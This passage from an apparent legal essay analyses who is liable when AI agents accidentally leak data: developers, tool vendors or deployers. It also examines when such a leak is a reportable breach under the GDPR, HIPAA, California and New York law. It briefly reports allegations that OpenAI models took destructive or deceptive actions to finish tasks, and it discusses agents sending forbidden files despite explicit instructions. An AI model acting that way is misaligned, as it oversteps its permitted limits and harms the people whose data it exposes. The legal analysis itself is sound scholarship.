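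The claimant would still have to show that a better warning would have changed what the deployer did. The retailer could say that it relied on its written instruction and would have closed the staff folder if it had known how often such instructions fail. The developer would reply that the retailer was free to change the settings and left the default in place. I expect courts would believe the retailer only if it had acted on other warnings.

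Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), another of the American Law Institute's summaries, a seller may also have to warn about a serious risk that it discovers after the sale, if it can identify the people at risk and reach them. This rule suits developers who run their models on their own servers, since they know who their customers are and can contact them all quickly. A clear warning would protect the developer and make the next leak easier for the deployer to foresee, so a claim under this rule depends mostly on the developer having failed to warn.

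### Product defect

Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, sometimes without proof of carelessness. The Restatement recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings, but liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects. For a design defect, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which raises most of the same problems as a negligence claim. California law is more favourable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once they prove that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

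A model's failure to follow an instruction is probably not a manufacturing defect, which exists when a product departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack in it. Every customer of a given model version gets the same weights, and a fault common to every copy looks like a design defect. A claimant could still argue that the model has departed from its design, because some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave.

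It is also uncertain whether a model is a product. The Restatement's definition covers tangible goods, and things such as electricity when people buy and use them in a similar way, but excludes services. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court held that the ideas in a mushroom guide whose readers had poisoned themselves were not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it is unsettled whether AI is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much liability the company bears.

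Product liability fits accidental disclosure worst on the question of harm. The Restatement covers harm to persons or property, plus financial loss that follows from it. An employee whose social security number reaches a recruitment agency has usually suffered neither kind of harm. The supplier could try to argue that its price list is property and that disclosure destroyed its value, since the US Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property for some constitutional purposes. That claim would be far from a typical product liability case, such as an injury from an exploding bottle.

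### A general-purpose model as a component

A developer that sells a finished agent is simply its manufacturer. If it sells only a model, and someone else builds the agent around it, section 5 of the Restatement gives it a further defence. The maker of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- the component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm
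- the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm

The rule exists because a company that sells valves or switches should not have to study the plans of every machine its customers build. The company lacks the expertise, and the customer is already responsible for the machine's safety.

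The model in an agent does more than a simple component such as a switch, because it chooses the recipient and the attachment. Developers also train models specifically to call tools and advertise them for that purpose. If a model picks the wrong files despite clear instructions, and does so across many customers' agents, the fault seems to lie in the model. A developer would say that the model was sound and the leak came from connecting it to an open file store. Like a switch, a general-purpose model cannot send an email by itself, and the developer may have thousands of customers whose agents it never sees. The developer has the better argument if the error occurs only with one retailer's disorganized folders.

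Selling access to a model with ordinary technical advice is unlikely to be enough participation, but helping a customer design its agent might be. According to Almazora, Anthropic offers Claude to financial advisers with connectors to client records and planning data. A developer that assembles so much of the agent can hardly claim that it only supplied a component.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a US federal judge allowed product liability claims to continue against the company behind a chatbot app and against Google. The mother of a teenager who had died by suicide brought the case, and she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its language models into the app. The judge had to assume that her allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge.

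### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) settles that software is a product, however the customer gets access to it. Its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) name the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would address several problems that claimants face in the US.

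According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, whose application to software is disputed. Developers release new models every few months, so the change should reach most agents fairly soon.

However, the directive does little for the victims of a leak because it covers only some kinds of damage. Article 6 lists death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A leak copies data without destroying or corrupting it. Under Recital 24, privacy infringements and pure economic loss should not by themselves trigger liability.

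The words "by themselves" leave room for a narrow set of claims. An employee who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder after a leak could claim for the illness as a personal injury, and for the losses that followed from it. The employee would still have to show that a model which mishandles files lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the leak caused the illness. Ordinary worry would not be enough. Companies cannot claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons. Strict liability under the directive therefore does not cover disclosure alone. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which the directive does not affect, is also limited to death, personal injury and damage to property.

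The directive leaves other claims intact, and the natural one for a leak of personal data is under the GDPR. But Article 82 of the GDPR makes only controllers and processors liable. A developer that runs the model on its own servers for a customer will often be a processor, liable if it broke a processor's duties or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. A claimant might argue that an order in the context window not to share staff files was such an instruction. The developer would answer that the customer instructed it to run the model, and that the customer's own program sent the email. The developer's argument seems stronger, though it would be weaker if the developer ran the whole agent.

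### Foreseeability and the developers' own statements

Negligence and design claims both depend on foreseeable harm, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI of 16 November 2026 is relevant here. It concerns the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, though these were intrusions and not accidental leaks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the main attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew its models behave unpredictably and can take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* also notes that the state blames OpenAI for choosing to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous.

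Only part of this argument applies to leaks. The complaint distinguishes the safeguards in OpenAI's released models from their removal during experiments, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that incidents in such testing are not evidence about ordinary use by customers. A developer makes no comparable decision about a particular retailer's email. However, a claimant normally has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer that knows its model sometimes takes unwanted steps to finish a task will struggle to argue that an unwanted attachment was unforeseeable.

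The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rather than product liability, so it does not have to prove a defect or an individual victim's loss. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That last point may be fair, but it also helps the state argue that the harm was foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

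Anthropic has made a similar but more cautious admission in its prospectus, where it anticipates claims for negligence, product liability and failure to warn over harm by autonomous agents, as Almazora reports. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) quotes the company's warning in an earlier version that agents' autonomy "could increase the potential for harm". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company called the law on agents unsettled, including whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else. The company also doubted whether the liability caps in its contracts would be "enforceable or adequate". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against shareholder claims, so these warnings are not a confession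 of liability, but a claimant could still use them to show that the developer had thought about errors by agents.

### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that they supply a general tool and the deployer decides how to use it. The deployer knows which files are secret and controls the data, permissions and checks, so it can prevent many leaks with one setting, while the developer would have to make the model reliable in every workplace. This is a good answer when the deployer gave the agent access that the task did not need, which seems to have been the problem in several of the reported incidents.

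If a developer sells an agent on its independence, a clause telling the customer to check everything should not count for much in its defence. Almazora reports Anthropic's position that communications with financial advisers' clients remain subject to human review and approval. But customers buy agents largely to avoid reading every email, and the Free Press Journal describes Anthropic's agents as built to run largely on their own for days at a time.

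The Free Press Journal reports that at a conference in September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw. His remarks did not lead to a rule.

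### The retailer's claim on the developer

If the retailer bought access to the model and built the agent itself, the 800 Californian staff could sue the developer for negligent design. Their best evidence that the fault lay in the model is the instruction it disobeyed. Under section 5, they would want test results showing that the same model disobeys similar instructions in other companies' agents. The developer would point to the open folders and the missing approval step. Even if the staff won that argument, they would have to show a legally recognised loss, and nobody yet knows whether the agency opened the folder.

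The 400 German staff would get nothing from the developer under the new directive for the disclosure alone, whether the model came out before or after 9 December. Their bank details are still intact, and no one has been injured. The retailer and its supplier are companies, so the directive gives them no claim over the access keys or the price list. The retailer would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

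The developer's position would be much worse if its records showed that, before release, the model had attached forbidden files in one of every 200 simulated invoice tasks, and the developer had told no customer. The retailer sends hundreds of invoices a month and could argue that it would never have relied on a written instruction had it known about the test results. The staff would then have a plausible failure-to-warn claim against the developer, though this would not excuse the retailer for leaving every folder open.

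## The case for holding the tool vendor responsible

An AI agent can open files and send information only through its tools, and the tool vendor sets the limits of those tools. The vendor decides whether an email connector can open the whole file store or a single folder, which addresses the agent can write to, and what the default settings are. A developer can make a leak less likely by training the model, but a vendor can make some leaks impossible. On this view, the vendor caused the leak if its default settings were too permissive or its permission check failed.

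The strength of the case against the vendor depends on what the tool did. Sometimes the tool works as documented and the agent misuses it. Sometimes it works as designed but by default gives agents far more access than they need. And sometimes it malfunctions, and a restriction the customer relied on has no effect.

### A tool that works as documented

If an agent instructs a connector to send the payroll file to the wrong person and the connector sends it, the connector's vendor has supplied what it promised. The Restatement's rule protecting makers of sound components fits connector vendors better than model developers, because a connector doesn't select the recipient or the attachment.

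A claimant could reply that manufacturers normally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and that a vendor advertising a connector for AI agents can foresee an agent picking the wrong file. The maker of an ordinary email program can rely on a person to notice the wrong name in the address line. A connector for agents could instead hold any attachment going outside the company until somebody approves it. But the vendor can't tell a payroll file going to the accountant from one going to a stranger, so it would have to hold every attachment, and many customers would switch the feature off. A vendor that offered the feature and explained it has probably done enough.

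### Unsafe defaults

The claim against the vendor is stronger when the customer's only mistake was to leave the default settings unchanged. Many customers will do that, so the vendor's choice of default determines the settings they use. The claim is also easier to prove than one against the model developer. Someone who argues that a model should have been better trained has to show that better training was possible, whereas a narrower default is easy to describe and often already exists as an option in the same product.

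The US Federal Trade Commission made this argument in 2011 against FrostWire, the maker of a file-sharing app for Android phones. It alleged that the app's default settings would share photos, videos and documents already on a phone, and that users were unlikely to realise this. FrostWire settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. Its users were also ordinary consumers, and a court might expect more of a company with an IT department.

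Connectors raise a similar problem when they get the same access as the person who sets them up. Asana, which makes project-management software, lets customers connect AI programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to tools. A user signs in with an Asana account and authorises the program to access the data. The connection works unless the customer has blocked that program. Customers on Asana's top plans can block programs themselves, but for the beta version everyone else had to ask Asana's support staff. An employee with wide access could therefore pass it to an agent without the employer making any decision.

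Microsoft (2025) told administrators that a feature for adding emails to prompts in Copilot, its AI assistant, required no action from them and that users would see only content they already had permission to access. Such a rule keeps employees from seeing each other's mail without permission, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending people outside the company something its user is allowed to read.

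European law makes the customer mostly responsible for default settings. Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller, here the customer, to ensure that only the personal data needed for each purpose is used by default. The recitals only encourage software producers to help. A controller that accepts a vendor's broad default has probably broken its own duty, and it is no defence that the vendor chose the setting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, will require manufacturers to sell software products with secure default settings. It covers online services only where they form part of such a product, so some connectors hosted by the vendor may fall outside it.

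### When the tool itself fails

Asana released its MCP server, the program that handles these connections, on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to users at other companies, and it took the server offline. Asana told customers on 16 June that no hack was involved, according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). A user could have seen only the kinds of projects, tasks and other records that the user's own permissions covered. Asana estimated that roughly 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

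UpGuard found no sign that anyone had viewed another company's data. Asana still asked customers to check what they had received through the server and delete anything that was not theirs, so it evidently thought some of them might have other companies' data. Asana's public status page was less informative. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces the entries, where Asana called the outage "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, a day before the server came back.

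The Asana bug is about as clear a case against a vendor as one could expect. A customer could have written perfect instructions, chosen the model that followed them most reliably and given its agent access to a single project, and the bug could still have exposed that project. The only effective precaution was not to connect at all. Customers had to ask Asana for the logs to find out whether their data had been exposed to other customers, so the vendor also held most of the evidence.

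Asana could defend itself by pointing to its documentation page, *MCP Server*, which describes the beta as experimental, supplied "as is" and prone to errors. That warning may weaken a claim by a customer that connected its most sensitive projects to the beta, but it should do little to weaken claims by the people whose details were in those projects, because they never agreed to it.

Companies can label emails as confidential and write data-loss policies, which restrict what software may do with sensitive material. Windows Central quotes an advisory in which Microsoft admitted that Copilot Chat was summarising emails despite a confidentiality label and a data-loss policy. Microsoft blamed an error in its code that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent and Drafts folders. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* explains that the customers' controls did not apply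 in those two folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery of the fault to 21 January 2026. DIGIT quotes Microsoft as saying it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide.

It's less clear that Copilot disclosed a secret to anyone, because the emails were in users' own folders and many people may only have read summaries of messages they had written themselves. The fault does show that a customer can choose the right settings and still not get the protection. Microsoft supplied the email program, the assistant and the controls, so it had no other supplier to blame. A retailer that connects one company's model to another company's mailbox would first have to find out which of them had failed.

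### Processor, controller or neither

Under the GDPR, a claim against the vendor depends on its role. The AEPD works this out by looking at what passes between the agent and the outside service:

| What the agent does | The service's likely role |
|---|---|
| Looks up opening hours or share prices, with nothing to identify the user | None |
| Sends a text without personal data for translation, and the service keeps a history for that user | Processor |
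| Sends personal data to a service that handles it for the customer | Processor |
| Obtains personal data from an outside body's own records, or passes data to an organisation such as an insurer | Separate controller |

An online email or file service that stores the retailer's staff records is therefore normally a processor. If it uses the records for its own purposes, such as training its models, it counts as a controller for that use under Article 28(10). The recruitment agency that receives the invoice is a controller in its own right. A vendor whose connector runs entirely on the customer's computers never handles the data, so it is neither a processor nor a controller, and a victim would have to sue it under some other body of law.

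Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. Their contract must bind the processor to act on the controller's documented instructions and keep the data secure. The processor must also tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. A processor that hires a subcontractor remains fully liable to the controller for the subcontractor's work. A business that sells an agent and sends the data to another company's model may therefore be liable to its customer for the model developer's failures.

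A broken permission check fits Article 82's test for processors fairly well, because the vendor may have breached its own duties, the controller's instructions or both. An order in an agent's context window is doubtful as an instruction, but a confidentiality label or folder restriction in the vendor's own settings is a much better candidate, because the vendor built those settings to receive the customer's orders. The vendor could reply that a programming error is not a decision to disobey. However, in *juris* the Court of Justice did not let a controller avoid liability by blaming an employee's mistake, and a processor's bug seems no better an excuse.

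A claimant could also argue that the vendor's security was inadequate. In *MediaMarktSaturn* the court held that one mistaken disclosure does not prove inadequate safeguards, so the claimant would want to know whether the vendor had tested that its customers' accounts were separated. Regulators can also fine processors directly. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group, an IT supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million over weak security that attackers had exploited.

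### Mobley v. Workday

US law has no general category of processor, and claimants have looked for other ways to reach vendors. The most prominent attempt comes from employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He was rejected every time, once within an hour of applying at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

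In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California let a discrimination claim against Workday proceed. She held that a company can be liable as employers' agent when they delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software does the rejecting. Otherwise, she reasoned, a vendor could secretly build a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination because the employers would not know. But the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants is not an agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections, because their software takes no part in the decision.

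The ruling concerned only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Lin has since also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. But in June 2026, The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* still described the vendor's status as an open question.

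*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the theory of vendor liability rests on the ordinary law of agency, and that the test is who holds the power to decide. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its tool's recommendations, even though a person formally has the last word. A company that publishes a model is not an agent if an employer runs the model alone. Chang supports this argument with California regulations of October 2025 that extend "agent" to those who exercise an employer's functions through automated systems, but these regulations apply to employment, not to data in general.

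The test mostly clears a connector's vendor of responsibility for a leak. A program that attaches whatever file the model names and sends it to whatever address the model supplies is close to Lin's email provider. The model chooses the file and the address, so the reasoning points towards the company that sells the finished agent, or perhaps the developer. It could also apply to a tool vendor whose product makes the choice, such as a search tool that ranks a company's files and gives the agent the ones it rates as relevant.

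A bigger obstacle to applying *Mobley* here is that Workday's status as an agent mattered because the discrimination statutes bind employers and their agents, and negligence law has no equivalent rule. A vendor is liable for its own carelessness if it owed the victim a duty, and being somebody's agent does not create that duty. In data law, a deployer that persuaded a court to call its vendor an agent might even become liable for the vendor's mistakes. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can face penalties for violations by a contractor that is its agent, although the contractor has duties of its own.

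### The vendors' reply

Vendors answer that the customer connected the agent and set its permissions. Atlassian, which sells software for managing projects and documents, tells customers that using MCP programs with its products is a "customer-elected action". It advises them to give the AI only the access it needs, require human approval before any action that changes data, vet every tool and keep logs.

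This is a good reply to a customer that had clear options and picked the widest. But it assumes that suitable controls exist, that the customer can use them and that they work. Some Asana customers could not block the beta connector without help, and Microsoft's customers had set controls that failed.

The warnings may also be incomplete. The risks Atlassian lists all involve attackers, who might hide commands in a document or set up a fake tool. Its advice would help against accidents too, but a customer could conclude from the note that an agent working only with trusted files is safe.

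### The retailer's connector

The retailer's connector gave the agent access to every folder by default, and nobody changed the setting. The 800 Californian staff could argue that an invoicing tool did not need staff records, and that a connector which opened nothing until the customer chose a folder would have prevented the leak. A court would probably put most of the blame on the retailer if it had clicked past a clear list of folders, but the vendor's share should be much larger if the setting was three menus deep and the setup screen never mentioned it.

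The 400 German staff have a weaker claim against the vendor. Even if the vendor ran the connector on its own servers and was a processor, it had received no narrower instruction. The order not to share staff files was in the agent's context window, where the vendor would not have seen it. Unless the open default was a security failing by the vendor, liability under Article 82 probably falls on the retailer.

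If the retailer had instead restricted the connector to the invoice folder and a bug had bypassed the restriction, the vendor would have departed from a recorded instruction, and the staff in both places would have a much better case against it. The retailer could show that it had taken the obvious precaution, though it might still have to explain why it had trusted this vendor. If the retailer had ticked every folder itself to save time, the staff would have a weak case against the vendor.

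## Whether an accidental disclosure counts as a reportable breach

The retailer may have to report its agent's email even if no court would make it pay. That depends on whether the email meets the legal definition of a breach. California passed the first state breach notification law in 2002, after hackers broke into a computer holding the payroll records of about 265,000 public employees. Most US states still define a breach in terms that fit theft better than accidents. European law and two US health rules define it broadly enough to include most accidents.

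### The broad definition

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, by accident or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. The definition covers any personal data, and the UK's version has the same wording. Guidelines 9/2022 on breach notification, issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree on common guidance, class any "unauthorised or accidental disclosure" as a breach of confidentiality. Figures from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), regularly show email to the wrong recipient among the most common incidents that organisations report.

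An accidental disclosure can be a "breach of security" even if nobody broke in and every program ran as designed. The EDPB treats a breach as an event, whoever is at fault, and includes incidents that arise from an organisation's own handling of data. *MediaMarktSaturn* does not settle this question, because its ruling on mistaken disclosures was about whether the controller had infringed the GDPR. If a breach required fault, every report to a regulator would be an admission of fault, and a careful organisation would never have to report anything. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the AEPD warns that badly configured access rights for AI agents can lead to unauthorised disclosure to third parties, which is very close to the wording of Article 4(12).

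The EDPB works through several misdirected messages in Guidelines 9/2022 and in Guidelines 01/2021, a collection of sample cases. The controller must keep an internal record of every breach, but its other duties vary:

| What happened | Tell the regulator? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank sent one customer's statement to another | Yes | Only if the risk is high |
| A file on many students went to a mailing list of more than 1,000 people | Yes | Depends on the data and the likely consequences |
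| An office emailed more than 60,000 jobseekers a file containing all their social security numbers | Yes | Yes |
| An insurer's enveloping machine put two customers' letters in one envelope | Yes | No |
| A shop swapped two shoe orders and their packing bills | No | No legal duty, but the shop needs their help |
| An insurance agent received data on two dozen extra customers, reported it at once and deleted it | No | No |

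The enveloping machine is the closest of these to an AI agent. No employee put the second letter in the envelope, but the EDPB still called it a breach and thought the regulator should be told, because a stranger had learnt a policyholder's date of birth, vehicle registration number and insurance rates. That reasoning doesn't depend on a person having made the mistake. The security blog secureagentics also considers it a reportable breach if a support agent emails a customer's medical history to a stranger. Its example involves an attacker, but the definition of a breach does not require one.

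The GDPR definition can also cover disclosure to the company that runs an AI system. In August 2024, the Dutch data protection regulator said it had received several breach reports about employees entering patients' or customers' details into chatbots.

The US HIPAA rules apply to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. Under eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, a breach is an "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of protected health information that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises its security or privacy. A disclosure can therefore be a breach even if nobody takes the data. If a hospital's agent emails test results to the wrong clinic, the hospital has disclosed them even if the clinic never opens the message.

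Many health apps fall outside HIPAA but under the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, which applies to companies that keep personal health records for consumers. The rule defines a breach as acquisition of the data without the individual's authorisation, and amendments made in 2024 specify that this includes acquisition through "a data breach or an unauthorized disclosure". The law firm Wyrick takes this to cover disclosures that go beyond what the individual authorised. Even before the amendments, the FTC used the rule in 2023 against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company that had sent users' health data to advertisers. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. It had shared the data deliberately, but the amended wording would also cover an agent mistakenly emailing one user's records to another.

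### The narrow definition in most US states

California Civil Code section 1798.82, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446*, defines a breach as the "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that undermines the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. A business must notify residents whose unencrypted information "was, or is reasonably believed to have been, acquired by an unauthorized person".

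Personal information here means a name together with a listed item, such as a social security number, a passport number, medical information or genetic data. A bank account number counts only if any code needed to access the account is disclosed with it. A username or email address with its password also counts, even without a name. An email that gave a stranger every employee's salary, home address and disciplinary record would probably not be a breach under this section.

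The section does not define "acquisition". People can acquire things that others send them, and the recipient of an email holds a copy it can open at any time. A deployer could still argue that acquiring means taking, so a company hasn't acquired an attachment it didn't request, especially if nobody has opened it. The duty to notify also arises on a reasonable belief that the data was acquired, so a business can't wait for proof that somebody read the file.

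Companies seem to follow the second reading. In a 2016 report on four years of breach notifications, California's attorney general attributed about one in six of the breaches to errors, such as sending data to the wrong person. This is only modest evidence of what the law requires, since a cautious company may notify when it does not have to.

New York's definition is a little wider. Section 899-aa of its General Business Law, as published by FindLaw, covers "unauthorized access to or acquisition of" private information. ZwillGen, another law firm, counted New York as the fifth state to include access alone. A business may consider signs that someone viewed or used the information as evidence of access, and signs that it was copied or is in an unauthorised person's "physical possession and control" as evidence of acquisition. An attachment on the recipient's mail server seems to fit possession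 and control, although the statute's example is a lost or stolen computer.

### When low risk excuses notice

Under the GDPR, the controller must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. It must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The EDPB's factors for assessing risk include how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, how easily someone could identify them and who received it. The EDPB advises controllers to notify if they are in doubt, and there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

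The EU may soon raise the first of these thresholds. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that controllers report a breach to the regulator only if it is likely to cause a high risk. Under that rule, the insurer with the enveloping machine would not have had to report its breach. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the member states want to revise which breaches controllers must report, but that no obligation has changed yet. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

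HIPAA's test is about what happened to the data. An impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a "low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". It must consider at least four factors:

- the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- who received or used it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
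- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

The rule used to be more lenient. In the version published by HHS (2010), the US health department, a disclosure was a breach only if it posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. Since 2013, a hospital that can't find out what happened has had to notify. An agent's logs are therefore important, because without them the hospital may be unable to show what the agent sent or to whom.

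The FTC's rule also puts the burden of proof on the company. In the text published on CustomsMobile, unauthorised access counts as acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence that nobody acquired the data or could reasonably have done so.

New York excuses a business from notifying the people affected only if authorised persons disclosed the information inadvertently and the business reasonably determines that the exposure is unlikely to lead to misuse of the information or financial harm (or, for online passwords, emotional harm). The business must keep that determination in writing for at least five years and, if the incident affects more than 500 residents, send it to the state's attorney general.

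California has no risk-of-harm threshold, according to DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary. A business that emails one social security number to a completely trustworthy stranger must notify the person it belongs to. There is a reasonable case for this strictness, since a business judging its own mistake has an interest in finding the risk low. The drawback is that people receive notices about harmless errors and may start to ignore them, which the EDPB calls notification fatigue.

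Encryption is the other common reason a disclosure need not be reported, but it will seldom apply after an agent's mistake. A file store that encrypts its documents decrypts them for any authorised user. The agent opens the file as an authorised user, so the copy it attaches is readable.

### Exceptions written for people

California's definition of a breach excludes cases where "an employee or agent" of the business acquires personal information in good faith and for the purposes of the business. New York has nearly the same exception. A deployer could argue that its AI agent is an "agent" and opened the staff folder in good faith. The legislature presumably meant an agent in the legal sense, who must be a person under the Restatement of Agency. But the exception exists so that businesses need not report their own internal handling of data, and that reason also applies to handling by software.

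Whether the AI agent is a tool or an "agent" probably makes no difference to whether the exception covers an outgoing email. If it is a tool, opening the folder gave the records to nobody outside the business, except perhaps the developer whose servers ran the model, and a developer working under contract would normally be authorised to receive them. If it is an "agent", the exception applies only as long as the information is not "subject to further unauthorized disclosure". Either way, opening the folder is not a breach, but the exception does not cover sending the email.

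The retailer could also argue that the recruitment agency was its legal agent and acquired the records in good faith. This argument fails because the agency did not acquire them for the retailer's purposes. The retailer had no purpose in giving recruiters its staff's social security numbers.

New York's exception for inadvertent disclosure by "persons authorized to access private information" matters more, because it can excuse an email that has already gone out. It may not cover an AI agent, since "persons" seems to describe staff with access rights and courts tend to read exceptions to consumer protection laws narrowly. But on the tool view, the email is the deployer's own act, and the exception could apply to the deployer. New York's general rules for interpreting its statutes count corporations as persons, and a company is surely authorised to access its own payroll. The business would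 still have to show that harm was unlikely.

I find the second reading more convincing, because it would be odd if a company could stay silent about a clerk's harmless mistake but had to notify everyone affected when software made the same one. But the exception should not cover an agent that used its own login to open files that the employee instructing it had no right to see, because the deployer would find it hard to name an authorised person who made the disclosure. New York's attorney general could settle the question in a published opinion, and the office will presumably first encounter it in the written determinations that businesses submit.

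HIPAA's exclusion for accidental access is the hardest to apply to AI agents. It covers unintentional access or use by "a workforce member or person acting under the authority" of the organisation, if it was in good faith and within the scope of authority. HIPAA's general definitions limit the workforce to employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under the organisation's direct control, and define a person as a human being or a legal entity, so an AI agent is neither a workforce member nor a person. If a hospital's agent opens the wrong patient's chart while drafting a letter and then discards it, the exclusion, read literally, might not apply. The hospital would then have to carry out a risk assessment that it could have skipped if a nurse had made the same mistake.

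The hospital could answer that a nurse was using the agent, so the access was the nurse's and within the nurse's authority. This argument works if the nurse gave the agent the task, but it is weaker if the agent runs overnight with nobody in charge of it. The health department could resolve the question with brief guidance on whether access by software counts as access by the people who operate it. The exclusion would not cover an email to an outsider, because it applies to access and use but not disclosure.

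### If only colleagues saw the data

Sometimes the data never leaves the organisation, as Meta said of its March 2026 incident. This can still be a breach under the GDPR. The EDPB's guidelines give the example of data sent by accident to the wrong department. If the controller can trust its own staff not to read or use the data, it may only need to record the breach internally.

HIPAA excludes from its definition of a breach an inadvertent disclosure by one person authorised to access patient data to another at the same organisation, if nobody then uses or discloses the data improperly. The exclusion covers a chart sent to the wrong doctor but not one sent to the canteen manager. The word "person" causes the same difficulty here if an AI agent sent the chart.

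In California, a colleague who receives a staff file by mistake and deletes it has probably acquired it in good faith. The acquisition arguably served no purpose of the business, but reading the law that strictly would require notification for every accidental internal disclosure of a social security number, which the legislature can hardly have intended. A colleague who reads the file out of curiosity is harder to excuse.

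If staff could have opened the data but nobody did, there was probably no acquisition under California law. New York's wider definition would probably not change the result, because the deployer could point out that there is no sign anyone viewed the information. The deployer needs access logs to show this, and the agent that made a folder visible to everyone may also have been the first to open it.

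### If the recipient promises to delete the data

Whether a promise to delete the data removes the duty to notify depends largely on whether the law has a risk threshold. The EDPB accepts that a controller may trust a recipient it knows well, such as a regular supplier, to return or destroy data sent in error. This may reduce the risk enough that nobody needs to be notified, but the disclosure is still a breach. The insurance agent in the EDPB's example had a duty of professional secrecy, reported the mistake himself and confirmed the deletion in writing. The office that emailed the jobseekers' file asked the recipients to delete it, but could not make them do so or check that they had.

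Under HIPAA, a recipient's promise counts as one way of reducing the risk, particularly if the recipient has a legal duty to protect patient data. In New York, it can support the written determination that misuse is unlikely. It helps much less in California, which has no harm threshold, because the recipient has already acquired the information. There it is useful mainly as part of the evidence that the recipient never really had the data, for example because a filter blocked the attachment.

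The recipient may also have an AI agent that sorts its email. That agent could open the attachment and copy parts of it into its notes before any person sees the message. The recipient could then delete the email and truthfully report that nobody read it, while the data remains in the agent's memory. The EDPB's two sets of guidelines do not cover this. A deployer that relies on the recipient's promise should probably ask whether an agent processed the email.

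### If the agent could read the file but not send it

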